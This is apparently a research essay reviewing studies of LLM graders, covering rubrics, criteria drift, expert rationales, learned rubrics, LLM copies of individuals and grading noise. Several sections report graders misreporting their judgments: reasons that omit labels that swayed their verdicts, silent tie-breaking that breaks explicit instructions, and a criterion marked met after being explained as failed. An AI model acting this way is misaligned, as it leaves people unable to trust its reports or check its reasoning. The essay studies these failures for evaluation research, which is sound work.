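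Poor criteria can make an LLM grader less accurate than it would be with none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%.

RubricBench also gives some idea of how much accuracy drops when an expert leaves criteria out. When Zhang and colleagues randomly kept only two of the human criteria for each request, Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% when they kept up to eight. The choice of LLM made a similar difference. With the full human criteria, accuracy ranged from 73.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 85.3% for Gemini-3-Flash.

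Some errors remained even when the criteria were right. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The LLM noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another, both answers met every criterion, and the LLM broke the tie with a consideration of its own. Han and Kim describe a more basic error, involving a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the answer asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had asked such questions and should fail, then marked the criterion as met.

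In the legal study, GPT-5.4 had trouble with negative points. It gave the higher-quality versions more positive points, but its deductions cancelled out the gain. When Yang, Chen and colleagues ignored those deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores recovered the intended order much better. Ignoring deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so the problem seems to come from how GPT-5.4 applied the rubric.

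So LLM graders do misread criteria, but I would not expect more accurate reading to fix most of the problem. The lawyers who scored with rubrics were reading criteria from their own profession, and their total scores still tracked the intended quality poorly. On yes-or-no criteria, LLMs already agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. More of an expert's judgment seems to be lost earlier, when she turns it into a list of criteria. The evidence for this comes largely from one legal study whose measure of quality is disputed.

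Human criteria gave about 85% accuracy in RubricBench, while human-applied rubrics barely beat chance in the legal study, but the two studies used rubrics for different tasks. In many of RubricBench's pairs, one answer fails to do something the request requires, which a checklist can catch well. The versions compared in the legal study all came from the same LLM and differed mainly in depth and nuance. A company could reasonably trust a rubric to reject bad answers but not to choose among good ones, where wrong weights also do the most harm.

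One problem is that experts must write their criteria before they know what the answers will contain, so they may leave out a defensible alternative that they would recognise on reading it. Under German examination law, for example, examiners must not mark an unexpected conclusion wrong if a defensible and consistent argument supports it, and they may not penalise the same error twice when later steps follow from it. Grading with a rubric built around a model solution can break both rules. Nagl found no study that had tested an automated grader on such answers.

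## LLM graders given experts' reasons on particular cases

An expert explaining her verdict on an answer she has just read can point to what is good or bad about it, without having to foresee what other answers might contain. If such reasons capture more of how she actually judges than general rules do, the engineer should have the physician explain her ratings of a few dozen answers instead of asking her to write a rubric.

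### Criteria that change during grading

People often revise their criteria once they start grading outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine software practitioners build automatic checks for an LLM's work. The LLM had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to give outputs a thumbs up or down and settle on a set of checks.

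Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. They also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two required the entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Some differences between participants appeared only when they looked at particular outputs. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the LLM to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The software gave both the same check for the # character, which matched only the second participant's grades.

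Drift also affects verdicts. One participant twice failed an output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. A grader trained on those verdicts would learn a standard the participant had already dropped.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new LLM with different faults could lead them to change their criteria again. The participants were developers in a short session, not experts judging work in their own field. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also describes criteria drift, in a comparison of the criteria that domain experts and lay users set before and after seeing outputs.

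That paper raises the possibility that some drift is an overreaction. People mentioned certain topics less often once they were looking at outputs, perhaps because the examples had narrowed their attention. If the physician reads ten answers that all omit a warning, she may add a criterion about warnings and forget about tone. Reasons tied to particular cases can correct an incomplete rule, but they can also give too much weight to whatever was wrong with those cases.

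### Two experts and 30 categories of tutoring

He and colleagues compared rules and reasons directly in their study of mathematics tutoring. Two education researchers, both veteran teachers, had spent six months developing a codebook for sorting tutors' remarks into 29 kinds of move, such as giving a hint or encouraging the student, plus a category for everything else. The research team had six LLMs apply the earliest version of the codebook to 6,595 new remarks, then asked the two experts for help with the categories and remarks on which the LLMs disagreed.

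The same two experts helped in three ways. First, they accepted, rejected or changed new wording that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed for 12 categories in the codebook. Next, they answered 72 questions about rules, such as how to tell similar categories apart, without seeing the transcripts behind the questions. Finally, they read 120 disputed remarks in context, labeled each one and explained why, without seeing the LLMs' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook using their answers, and separately using their labels and explanations.

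To test each codebook, the team had the six LLMs apply it to 4,032 other remarks, then compared the LLMs' combined labels with the experts' agreed labels.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Agreement with the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by the LLM alone | none | 53.1% |
| LLM's proposals, edited by experts (two versions) | 0.9 hours | 52.0% and 53.7% |
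| Rewritten from answers about rules (four versions) | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Rewritten from explained labels | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

An agreement of 64.9% is fairly good given that there were 30 categories to choose from and the two experts initially disagreed with each other on 336 (41%) of the first 825 remarks they labelled.

Explained labels helped most where the LLMs had disagreed most. For the ten most disputed categories, they raised the score from 0.30 to 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The best version based on answers about rules reached 0.53, and the experts' final codebook reached 0.43. For the ten least disputed categories, explained labels raised the score from 0.66 to 0.73, while answers about rules made almost no difference.

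The poor results for editing suggest that experts don't easily repair a plausible draft. When the LLM wrote its proposals, it had to guess which side of a disputed boundary the experts favoured, and experts who reviewed the guesses barely improved on them.

LLMs can also make criteria much worse when they revise them by themselves. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a set of rubrics for judging reports passed 35 of 36 correct reports. After Claude Opus revised the rubrics freely, they passed only two in one run and four in another, mainly because Opus added demands for advice on fixing the problems. The stricter rubrics caught more unforeseen omissions, but they were useless for telling good reports from bad. In another set of rubrics, Opus deleted an open-ended check for completeness because it was vague. The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubrics caught then fell from 100%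 to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Our physician, who says she mostly looks for what an answer leaves out, could lose her most important criterion this way.

Three hours of explained labels outperformed the experts' final codebook, which took six months, but the experts did the three tasks after finishing the codebook and could draw on everything they had already learned. An LLM also wrote the winning version, and its wording may suit other LLMs better than wording meant for people.

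The comparison between explained labels and answers about rules is fairer, because an LLM wrote both codebooks and could revise about the same number of categories (24 and 25). The gap of 4.4 percentage points is about 180 of the 4,032 remarks. But the experts always answered the questions a week or two before they explained the cases. They rated the questions 7 out of 7 for raising important distinctions they hadn't considered, so the questions may have improved the explanations.

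The study also covers only two experts and one project, and each LLM applied each codebook once. Explained labels beat the final codebook under all eight methods of combining the six LLMs' labels, but all eight used the same labels, so they aren't separate replications.

### Labels, rationales or both

The experts both labelled and explained each of the 120 remarks, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the rationales. He and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole procedures and did not isolate the effect of the form of the experts' input. The labels alone could have helped a lot, since they showed the LLM where the experts drew each disputed boundary.

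There is still reason to expect labels and rationales to work better together. Suppose the physician rates an answer 3 out of 10. The answer's tone, its length or a missing warning could explain the rating, and the engineer would need many more ratings to tell which. If the physician writes that the answer never mentions an ambulance, she has probably named something she noticed, because people report what they notice fairly well.

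An expert may be wrong about how much a reason she gave mattered to her verdict, but her other ratings can correct that. If she complains about missing side effects in 40 answers and still passes 35 of them, missing side effects can't have much effect on her verdicts. A general rule such as "answers should list side effects" comes with no verdicts to check it against.

To test this, researchers could build four codebooks from the same 120 remarks. One would use only the experts' labels, one only their explanations, and one both. The fourth would combine the experts' labels with an outsider's explanations. Nisbett and Wilson would expect the outsider's explanations to work about as well as the experts' own. No published study of graders seems to have made this comparison.

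Even a good rationale concerns only one case, so someone has to decide which other cases it applies to. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes software that helps instructors check LLM-written feedback to programming students by turning the instructors' corrections into criteria. In early interviews and trials, instructors hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would hold beyond the case they had corrected. The software now shows which pieces of feedback a criterion matches and why, so instructors can check the results before sending anything to students.

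### An expert's comments as examples

An engineer can also put the physician's explained verdicts directly into the grader's prompt without rewriting them, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested this approach on ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, a legal expert and two computer programs had picked out passages meant to explain why the court found a violation. A second expert judged whether each of the 30 sets of passages supported that finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it.

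Three LLMs then made the same judgments, first without examples and then with the second expert's assessments and comments on four other cases. The table shows their agreement with that expert, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| LLM | Sufficient: no examples | Sufficient: with comments | Supportive: no examples | Supportive: with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |
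| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The comments raised agreement in three of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. Average agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but with only 30 sets of passages, the uncertainty is much larger than that increase. Llama's 0.40, for instance, has a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.71. Rewriting the expert's brief notes in more formal language didn't help, as average agreement was then 0.14.

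The three LLMs were also much weaker than current ones, and the task was unusual because most of the passages the programs picked out were broken fragments. The study is therefore poor evidence against using comments as examples, but it does show that putting an expert's comments in the prompt doesn't reliably improve a grader.

A larger project got better results by giving the LLM an example from the same task it was grading. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education, most with 15 to 40 criteria each. For each of 245 tasks, experts marked one GPT-5 answer on every criterion and explained each mark, and senior experts checked their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given this marked answer whenever it graded another LLM's answer to the same task.

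Liu and colleagues report that when an LLM grader was given one example answer with marks and reasons, its agreement with experts exceeded its disagreement by 52 percentage points, which they describe as significantly better than grading without an example. If there were no ties, the grader agreed with experts 76% of the time. The marks, rather than the reasons, might have produced most of the improvement by showing how strictly to read each criterion. One marked answer also can't show how experts treat a fault it doesn't contain.

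### Criteria learned from verdicts

Experts can also give only their verdicts and let an LLM write the grading criteria. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts choosing the better report in each pair. An LLM then learned by trial and error to write a rubric for each question. It earned a reward when a second LLM, scoring both reports with that rubric, gave the higher score to the report most experts had preferred. It also earned smaller rewards for rubrics that were well formed and sensible.

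The table shows how often different rubrics led to the experts' choice on pairs that the researchers had held back.

| Rubric | Agreement with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| Written for each question by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Written for each question by Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 58.5% |
| The same, after training on experts' choices | 65.7% |

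Training on experts' choices without their stated reasons improved the rubrics by about 7 percentage points. The choices contained useful information that nobody had to put into words, as was also the case when a computer induced rules from diagnosed soybean plants. The test set has only about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 points.

Any two of the experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for the grader. That limit is too low. The grader could in principle exceed it because its target was the majority vote of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's choice. Agreement also doesn't show that the learned rubrics reward what the experts valued. A criterion about the number of sources would score as well on agreement as one about sound argument if the two usually favoured the same report.

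Having experts review the criteria is meant to prevent this. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians choose between two chatbot answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, so two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. They agreed with the choices of the original users, who were mostly lay people, only 60% to 64% of the time, so the physicians' choices, even without reasons, already reflected some medical judgment. GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each question from the two answers and the majority's choice. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the corrections, repeating the process until they agreed.

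In effect, an LLM wrote the reasons for the physicians' verdicts and the physicians edited them. This resembles the editing that did so little for the tutoring codebook, although here GPT-5.1 had the physicians' choice to work from. The 111 physicians spent 632 hours in total, or about five and a half minutes per pair, shared among several people. Someone reviewing quickly can catch a false criterion more easily than a missing one.

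Training a small LLM with these criteria raised its score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, so the criteria were useful. But the score measures how well the trained LLM answers medical questions, not how often a grader using the criteria would choose the answer that physicians prefer. Lyu and colleagues then condensed the criteria into 119 general principles, from which an LLM writes rubrics for new questions. This makes the physicians' work reusable, but a principle that fits most of the original cases may not fit a new case.

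Shankar and colleagues tried a combination that takes less work. A person approves the criteria and grades a few outputs, then software writes several versions of a check for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the person's grades. In a test on 100 product descriptions, this method caught 73% of the bad ones using four approved criteria and 16 grades. A fully automatic system that chose its own criteria caught 49%, although it had all 100 grades. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions.

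The two systems did equally well on a second task, which involved records of medical calls. The researchers supplied both the criteria and the grades, so we would expect the two to match. Still, the result for product descriptions suggests that giving a grader the criteria can help more than giving it dozens of extra verdicts.

### LLM copies of individuals

Some builders skip the criteria and ask an LLM to answer as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such copies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Ordinary Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and the researchers gave each person's answers to an LLM. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their copies answered the same questions, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation.

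The correlation between people and their copies averaged 0.20 over 164 outcomes. The table compares the copies with LLMs given less information. Closeness is 100% minus the average error, where error is measured as a percentage of the answer scale.

| Information about the person | Closeness to the person's answer | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
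| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers instead of an LLM | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The closeness figures look good only because an LLM can guess how people in general will answer. The correlation is a better test of copying because it measures whether the copies of people who gave unusually high answers also gave high ones. Adding the self-reported answers raised the correlation from 0.15 with demographic facts alone to 0.20, but the copies still captured little of what set one person apart from another. The copies were not significantly better on closeness than LLMs that had only the demographic facts.

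Park and colleagues earlier reported much better results for copies of more than 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the copies matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues object that the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across questions for each person, so a copy got credit for knowing which answers are popular overall.

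A grader should be able to do better than 0.20, because the physician's ratings of chatbot answers, with her reasons, are far more informative about her next rating than a personality test is about someone's view of hiring algorithms. But the same mistake is possible, because if most physicians dislike an answer, a grader can match her low rating without having learned anything about her.

Sounding like a person is also different from judging like one. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a copy of one author from ten years of messages and had the author's friends and colleagues chat with it. They took the copy for the author in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend imitating the author, and picked the real author over the copy in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs clearly from chance, and the conversations tested style and personality more than judgment.

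Before their main experiment, He and colleagues ran a test closer to grading. They drew a profile of each tutoring expert from that expert's doctoral thesis and asked GPT-4o to label tutors' remarks as the expert would. The two simulated experts matched the real experts' agreed labels only 40% and 41% of the time. The researchers also had pairs of simulated experts debate the 336 remarks on which the real experts had first disagreed, with each starting from its expert's actual label. The pairs reached the experts' eventual decision in 47.6% of cases with the profiles and 52.1% without them. How someone writes about teaching in a thesis may be a poor guide to how she labels a tutor's remark.

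Training an LLM on a person's own labels and explanations gives it better material, but the explanations may not distinguish that person from others. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), LLMs learned to imitate individual annotators in this way. A separate LLM then tried to identify which of four annotators was being imitated by comparing each imitation with what the four had written about the same item. On a dataset about how two sentences relate, it did only moderately better than the 25% expected from guessing, because the annotators often cited the same evidence. On another dataset, annotators' habits of scoring and explaining were easier to recognise.

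This fits Nisbett and Wilson's expectation that people with similar ideas will give similar reasons. An engineer working with several physicians could check for the problem by building a separate grader from each physician's explained ratings and testing all the graders on new answers. If a physician's own grader predicts her ratings no better than her colleagues' graders do, it has learned only what the physicians have in common.

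## Whether an LLM follows the expert's policy or its own

A physician's rules and reasons can shape a grader only if the LLM applies them. Inheritance and correction both depend on the LLM doing so. Under substitution, the LLM reads the rules and reasons but judges as it would have without them.

LLMs have grading policies of their own. Each of the 21 LLM graders that Cao and colleagues studied weighted the grading criteria consistently, but the weights of different graders correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and the later Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. An engineer who chooses an LLM therefore also chooses a policy that the physician's instructions have to override.

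### Telling an LLM a court's weights

Weller and Barkett tested whether instructions can do that, using the weights they had derived from 1,000 human-rights rulings. Ten LLMs decided the same cases from 45 coded features, such as delay and access to counsel, first without guidance and then with a description of how strong an indicator each feature had been.

Without the instructions, three LLMs had a similarity to the court's weights above 0.82, while four were near or below zero. The instructions raised GPT-5.4-nano from −0.21 to 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to 0.63, and Minimax M2.7 from 0.59 to 0.77. None of the other seven improved significantly, though the best of them had little room to. Instructions can therefore replace much of an LLM's own policy. But GPT-5.4-nano with the instructions was still less similar to the court than GPT-5.4-mini without them (0.84), so the choice of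 LLM mattered about as much as the instructions.

Weller and Barkett also showed each LLM how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 about as much as the instructions had, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.50. Giving a grader a list of its deviations could therefore make it worse if it was already nearly right.

The instructions were better than most engineers could hope for, because they came from a regression on the court's rulings and not from its judges' own accounts. The study therefore tests whether LLMs follow a policy that somebody else has captured, and leaves open whether experts can state one. The regression was also only a partial account of the court. Given one case with a violation and one without, it would rank them correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (This measure is called the AUC.)

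### Steady decisions with the wrong weights

The same method failed on German credit data. Five LLMs classified 600 borrowers, half good risks and half bad, from 20 cues such as savings, employment and the length of the loan. The table compares the weights they gave the cues with those from a regression on the classifications in the data. The AUC here measures how well the cues predict the LLM's own decisions.

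| LLM | Similarity before instructions | Similarity after instructions | AUC for the LLM's decisions | Borrowers it called good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0.94 | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 5.5% |

With AUCs this high, the LLMs can't have been deciding at random. Each applied a consistent policy of its own, which a regression could recover. But before the instructions they were right in only 44% to 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.5% for the regression. They were as consistent as a bootstrapping model but lacked the expert's weights, which make such a model useful. By Goldberg's equation, consistency doesn't improve accuracy when the weights don't match the target at all.

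Weller and Barkett describe the target as the bank's decision policy and suggest that the LLMs may have resisted it because it was discriminatory. But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the labels record whether borrowers complied with their loan contracts, not what the bank decided. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, adds that everyone in the file had been judged creditworthy and had received a loan between 1973 and 1975. The file contains no refusals, so nobody can learn from it how the bank chose its borrowers.

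The supposed policy is therefore a set of weights fitted to repayment, and the LLMs failed to predict repayment. The weight on sex and marital status shows only that the variable was related to repayment among people who got loans, so it isn't evidence about the bank's loan officers. The variable also doesn't measure sex, since single men share a code with women who are not single.

Errors in the data may also explain why the instructions had so little effect. Weller and Barkett cite the older, widely used version of the data, whose documentation has severe coding errors. One code is reversed, so more than 95% of the borrowers appear to be foreign workers rather than Germans. If the LLMs read descriptions based on those codes, sensible reasoning could have led them to the wrong answer.

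The instructions did change what the LLMs relied on. The share of their weight on the borrower's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. Both moved towards the regression's weights. These shares ignore direction, so an LLM could rely on the right fact and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Weller and Barkett describe the instructions as giving the strength of each cue as an indicator. An LLM can't guess the direction of a mislabelled code the way it can guess that a long delay counts towards a violation of the right to a fair trial.

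LLMs may still resist some of an expert's policy. After the instructions, four of the five LLMs relied less on foreign-worker status, although the regression gave it a fair amount of weight. LLMs may well refuse to count a protected trait against someone, but these data are too flawed to show whether they would also refuse to adopt an expert's ordinary priorities.

### Filling the gaps in a rubric

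Most rubrics name criteria without ranking them, so they give an LLM less guidance than the court's weights did. Cao and colleagues tested four LLMs with such rubrics. For each of 17 datasets, they found the weights that best predicted the preferred answers and put the six most important attributes into a rubric. The table shows how often each LLM chose the preferred answer and how similar its captured weights were to the target weights.

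| LLM | Accuracy without rubric | Accuracy with rubric | Similarity without rubric | Similarity with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Every LLM became more accurate. Two also moved much closer to the target weights, but the smallest moved slightly away from them. A company that checked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the rubric had taught the smallest LLM to apply the target weights.

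The researchers also had a formula weigh the attributes instead of the LLM. The LLM compared the answers on the same six attributes, one at a time, and the formula combined the results. This was more accurate than the rubric for three of the LLMs and equally accurate for the fourth. The formula had an advantage, since its weights were fitted to thousands of preferred answers, while the rubric used those answers only to choose the attributes. But a version with all 87 attributes needed just 256 labelled pairs per dataset to improve every LLM by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points. If the engineer already has a few hundred of the physician's verdicts, he could use the LLM only to compare the answers on each attribute, and weigh the results with a formula fitted to those verdicts.

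When a rubric leaves a conflict open, an LLM tends to settle it without disclosing this. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this silent value completion. They told six LLMs which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the LLMs couldn't misread the answers. The instructions allowed an LLM to pick a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise the LLM had to call the pair undecided. The instructions also prohibited counting how many criteria each answer won.

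None of the six LLMs made a mistake when one answer was better throughout or when the two were equal. But when each answer had some advantage, such as one being complete and the other concise, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 pairs, depending on the LLM. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, an LLM chose the same answer both times in 577 cases. In all of them it chose the answer that won on more criteria, so the LLMs were weighting the criteria equally despite being told not to.

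These LLMs answered without reasoning first. When three LLMs reasoned first, they broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a priority that is missing from the rubric. With ordinary answers and a rubric that didn't rank its criteria, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the priority behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

A grader can also disagree with an expert because it interprets the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues showed this using only human ratings of chatbot answers. They applied the same rule to each rater's own scores on the criteria, and the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of comparisons. When they used other raters' average scores for the same answers, the result contradicted the preference in 28.8%. Raters may have adjusted their scores to fit their preferences, which would make the first figure too low. Still,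 a grader that copied the physician's policy perfectly could often disagree with her if the engineer gave it someone else's judgment of what is complete.

LLMs also differ from one another in this respect, mostly on the attributes that matter. Cao and colleagues found that when two LLMs chose different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute, but only about 65% of the time when the attribute was factual accuracy or the correctness of the final answer.

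### Recognising a cue without using it

An engineer who quizzes a grader on the physician's criteria learns little about whether it will apply them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios and gave them to 13 LLMs. In one test, two sources made conflicting claims. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, separately, which claim to believe. They then swapped the records and measured how many percentage points more often the LLM chose a claim when its source had the better record.

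| LLM | Identified the better source | Effect of the record on its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All five LLMs could identify the more reliable source. GPT-6 Sol's choices always reflected this, but Qwen3.8-27B's never did. Some LLMs relied on irrelevant details instead. The order of the reports on the page changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while the sources' records changed them by less than one point.

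Better instructions fixed part of the problem. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of the record on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Arranging the same facts by source added nothing, but then adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64. A second LLM of the same size reached 65 with the rule, while a smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed below 1 in every condition. These scenarios are artificial, and grading a chatbot's answer is a different task. But the result agrees with the human-rights court finding, where LLMs also changed how much weight they gave each cue when told how much it should count. An instruction such as "urgency matters more than anything else" will therefore probably work better than "consider urgency".

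An LLM can even draw the opposite conclusion from valid information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the lens model to six small LLMs asked to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. A simple classifier trained on the LLMs' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, so the LLMs contained the information. But their answers often ranked the texts in reverse, rating the human-written ones as more AI-like. The training that turns a raw LLM into an assistant made these answers worse on average, but it corrected several LLMs that had been doing badly on another task, judging whether negated statements were true.

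Laubrock also trained one of the LLMs on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. This improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but afterwards it ranked chat messages in reverse order. An engineer who trains a grader on an expert's verdicts would therefore be wise to retest it whenever the material changes.

### What LLM graders report about their own judgments

Most LLM graders write a short reason with each verdict, and an engineer might be able to tell from these reasons when a grader is using its own policy instead of the expert's. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested how much such reasons reveal. They gave six LLMs 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They added two invented labels after each pair, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels and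 measured how much the verdicts changed.

Swapping the date labels changed GPT-4o's choices on the factual questions by 30 percentage points, in favour of the answer labelled as newer. It changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the stories by 71 points. The dates did not appear in any of the reasons either LLM gave. Averaged over all the labels and LLMs, swapping labels moved verdicts by about 18 points for questions and 23 for stories, while the label appeared in 10% of the reasons for questions and 2% for stories.

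An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no mention of the labels. The newer study covers more LLMs and reports some exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, and both still favoured the newer answer. Both also often mentioned the author's ethnicity, though that label had almost no effect on their verdicts. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any of the LLMs.

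These LLMs are now old, and they were asked only for a brief reason. A date may also be reasonable to consider in a scientific answer, although that is harder to defend in a story. Even so, the pattern is close to the one Nisbett and Wilson found among shoppers, who never cited the position of the stockings. In the credit study, Claude also made the opposite error of overstating a factor's importance. It called foreign-worker status highly important in 57% of cases, although that factor accounted for at most 15% of its captured weights. The Plymouth doctors similarly overrated their minor cues.

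LLMs do better when asked directly how heavily they weigh each attribute. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers measured the weights the LLMs had learned, then asked them in a new conversation how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

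The stated and captured weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain this, because reports from the original, untrained versions were almost unrelated to the captured weights. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for people who weren't among the examples. They also rose for choices that the LLMs had never been trained to make, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The trained LLMs' reports were almost as accurate as those of the people choosing homes.

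Plunkett and colleagues' results don't establish that the LLMs were observing themselves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a report is introspective only if it depends on internal states that nobody could infer from the input and comes from a representation of those states, as when a person notices that she is guessing. They re-examined other experiments in which LLMs seemed to read their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against inference from the input, but note that the LLMs may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

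An engineer can use an accurate description whatever its source. The source would matter if a prompt changed the grader's policy. An LLM that has stored the fact that it values completeness might still report this after the physician's rubric had made it put urgency first. Neither study tested this. The engineer also needs the grader's self-description less than the physician's, because he can have the grader rate a thousand systematically varied answers and estimate how much weight it gives each factor.

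### Noise between runs

An LLM grader, unlike a bootstrapping model, may rate the same answer differently each time because its output is partly random. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect using 1,753 questions with four answers each, one of them correct. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 to 10. The correct answer got the highest score 71.7% of the time with one rating per answer, and 81.5% of the time with the average of eight ratings. Most of the improvement came from the first three ratings.

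Much of that improvement may come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham, of the company Composo AI, counted every tie as an error. Whole-number ratings tie more often than averages do, so averaging cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, and a coin toss had settled it, the single ratings would have scored about 81.9% and the averages about 83.8%, a gain of only 2 points. The real benefit of reducing noise is somewhere between 2 and 10 points.

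Engineers often try to remove the randomness by setting the LLM's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word at each step. Even at that setting, averaging eight runs raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so the runs can't have been identical. But ratings of the same answer typically had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, far less than that of a physician who gives an answer 7 on Monday and 4 on Friday. LLM graders thus come close to the consistency that bootstrapping requires, and averaging a few runs brings them closer.

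Repeated runs can't correct a steady error. If a grader's ratings are off by b points on average and vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the average of k runs has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/k

Suppose a grader scores long answers one point too high on average, and its scores for the same answer vary between runs with a standard deviation s of 0.3. For a long answer, a single run has an expected squared error of 1.09. Averaging eight runs reduces it to 1.01, and averaging more runs can't reduce it below 1.

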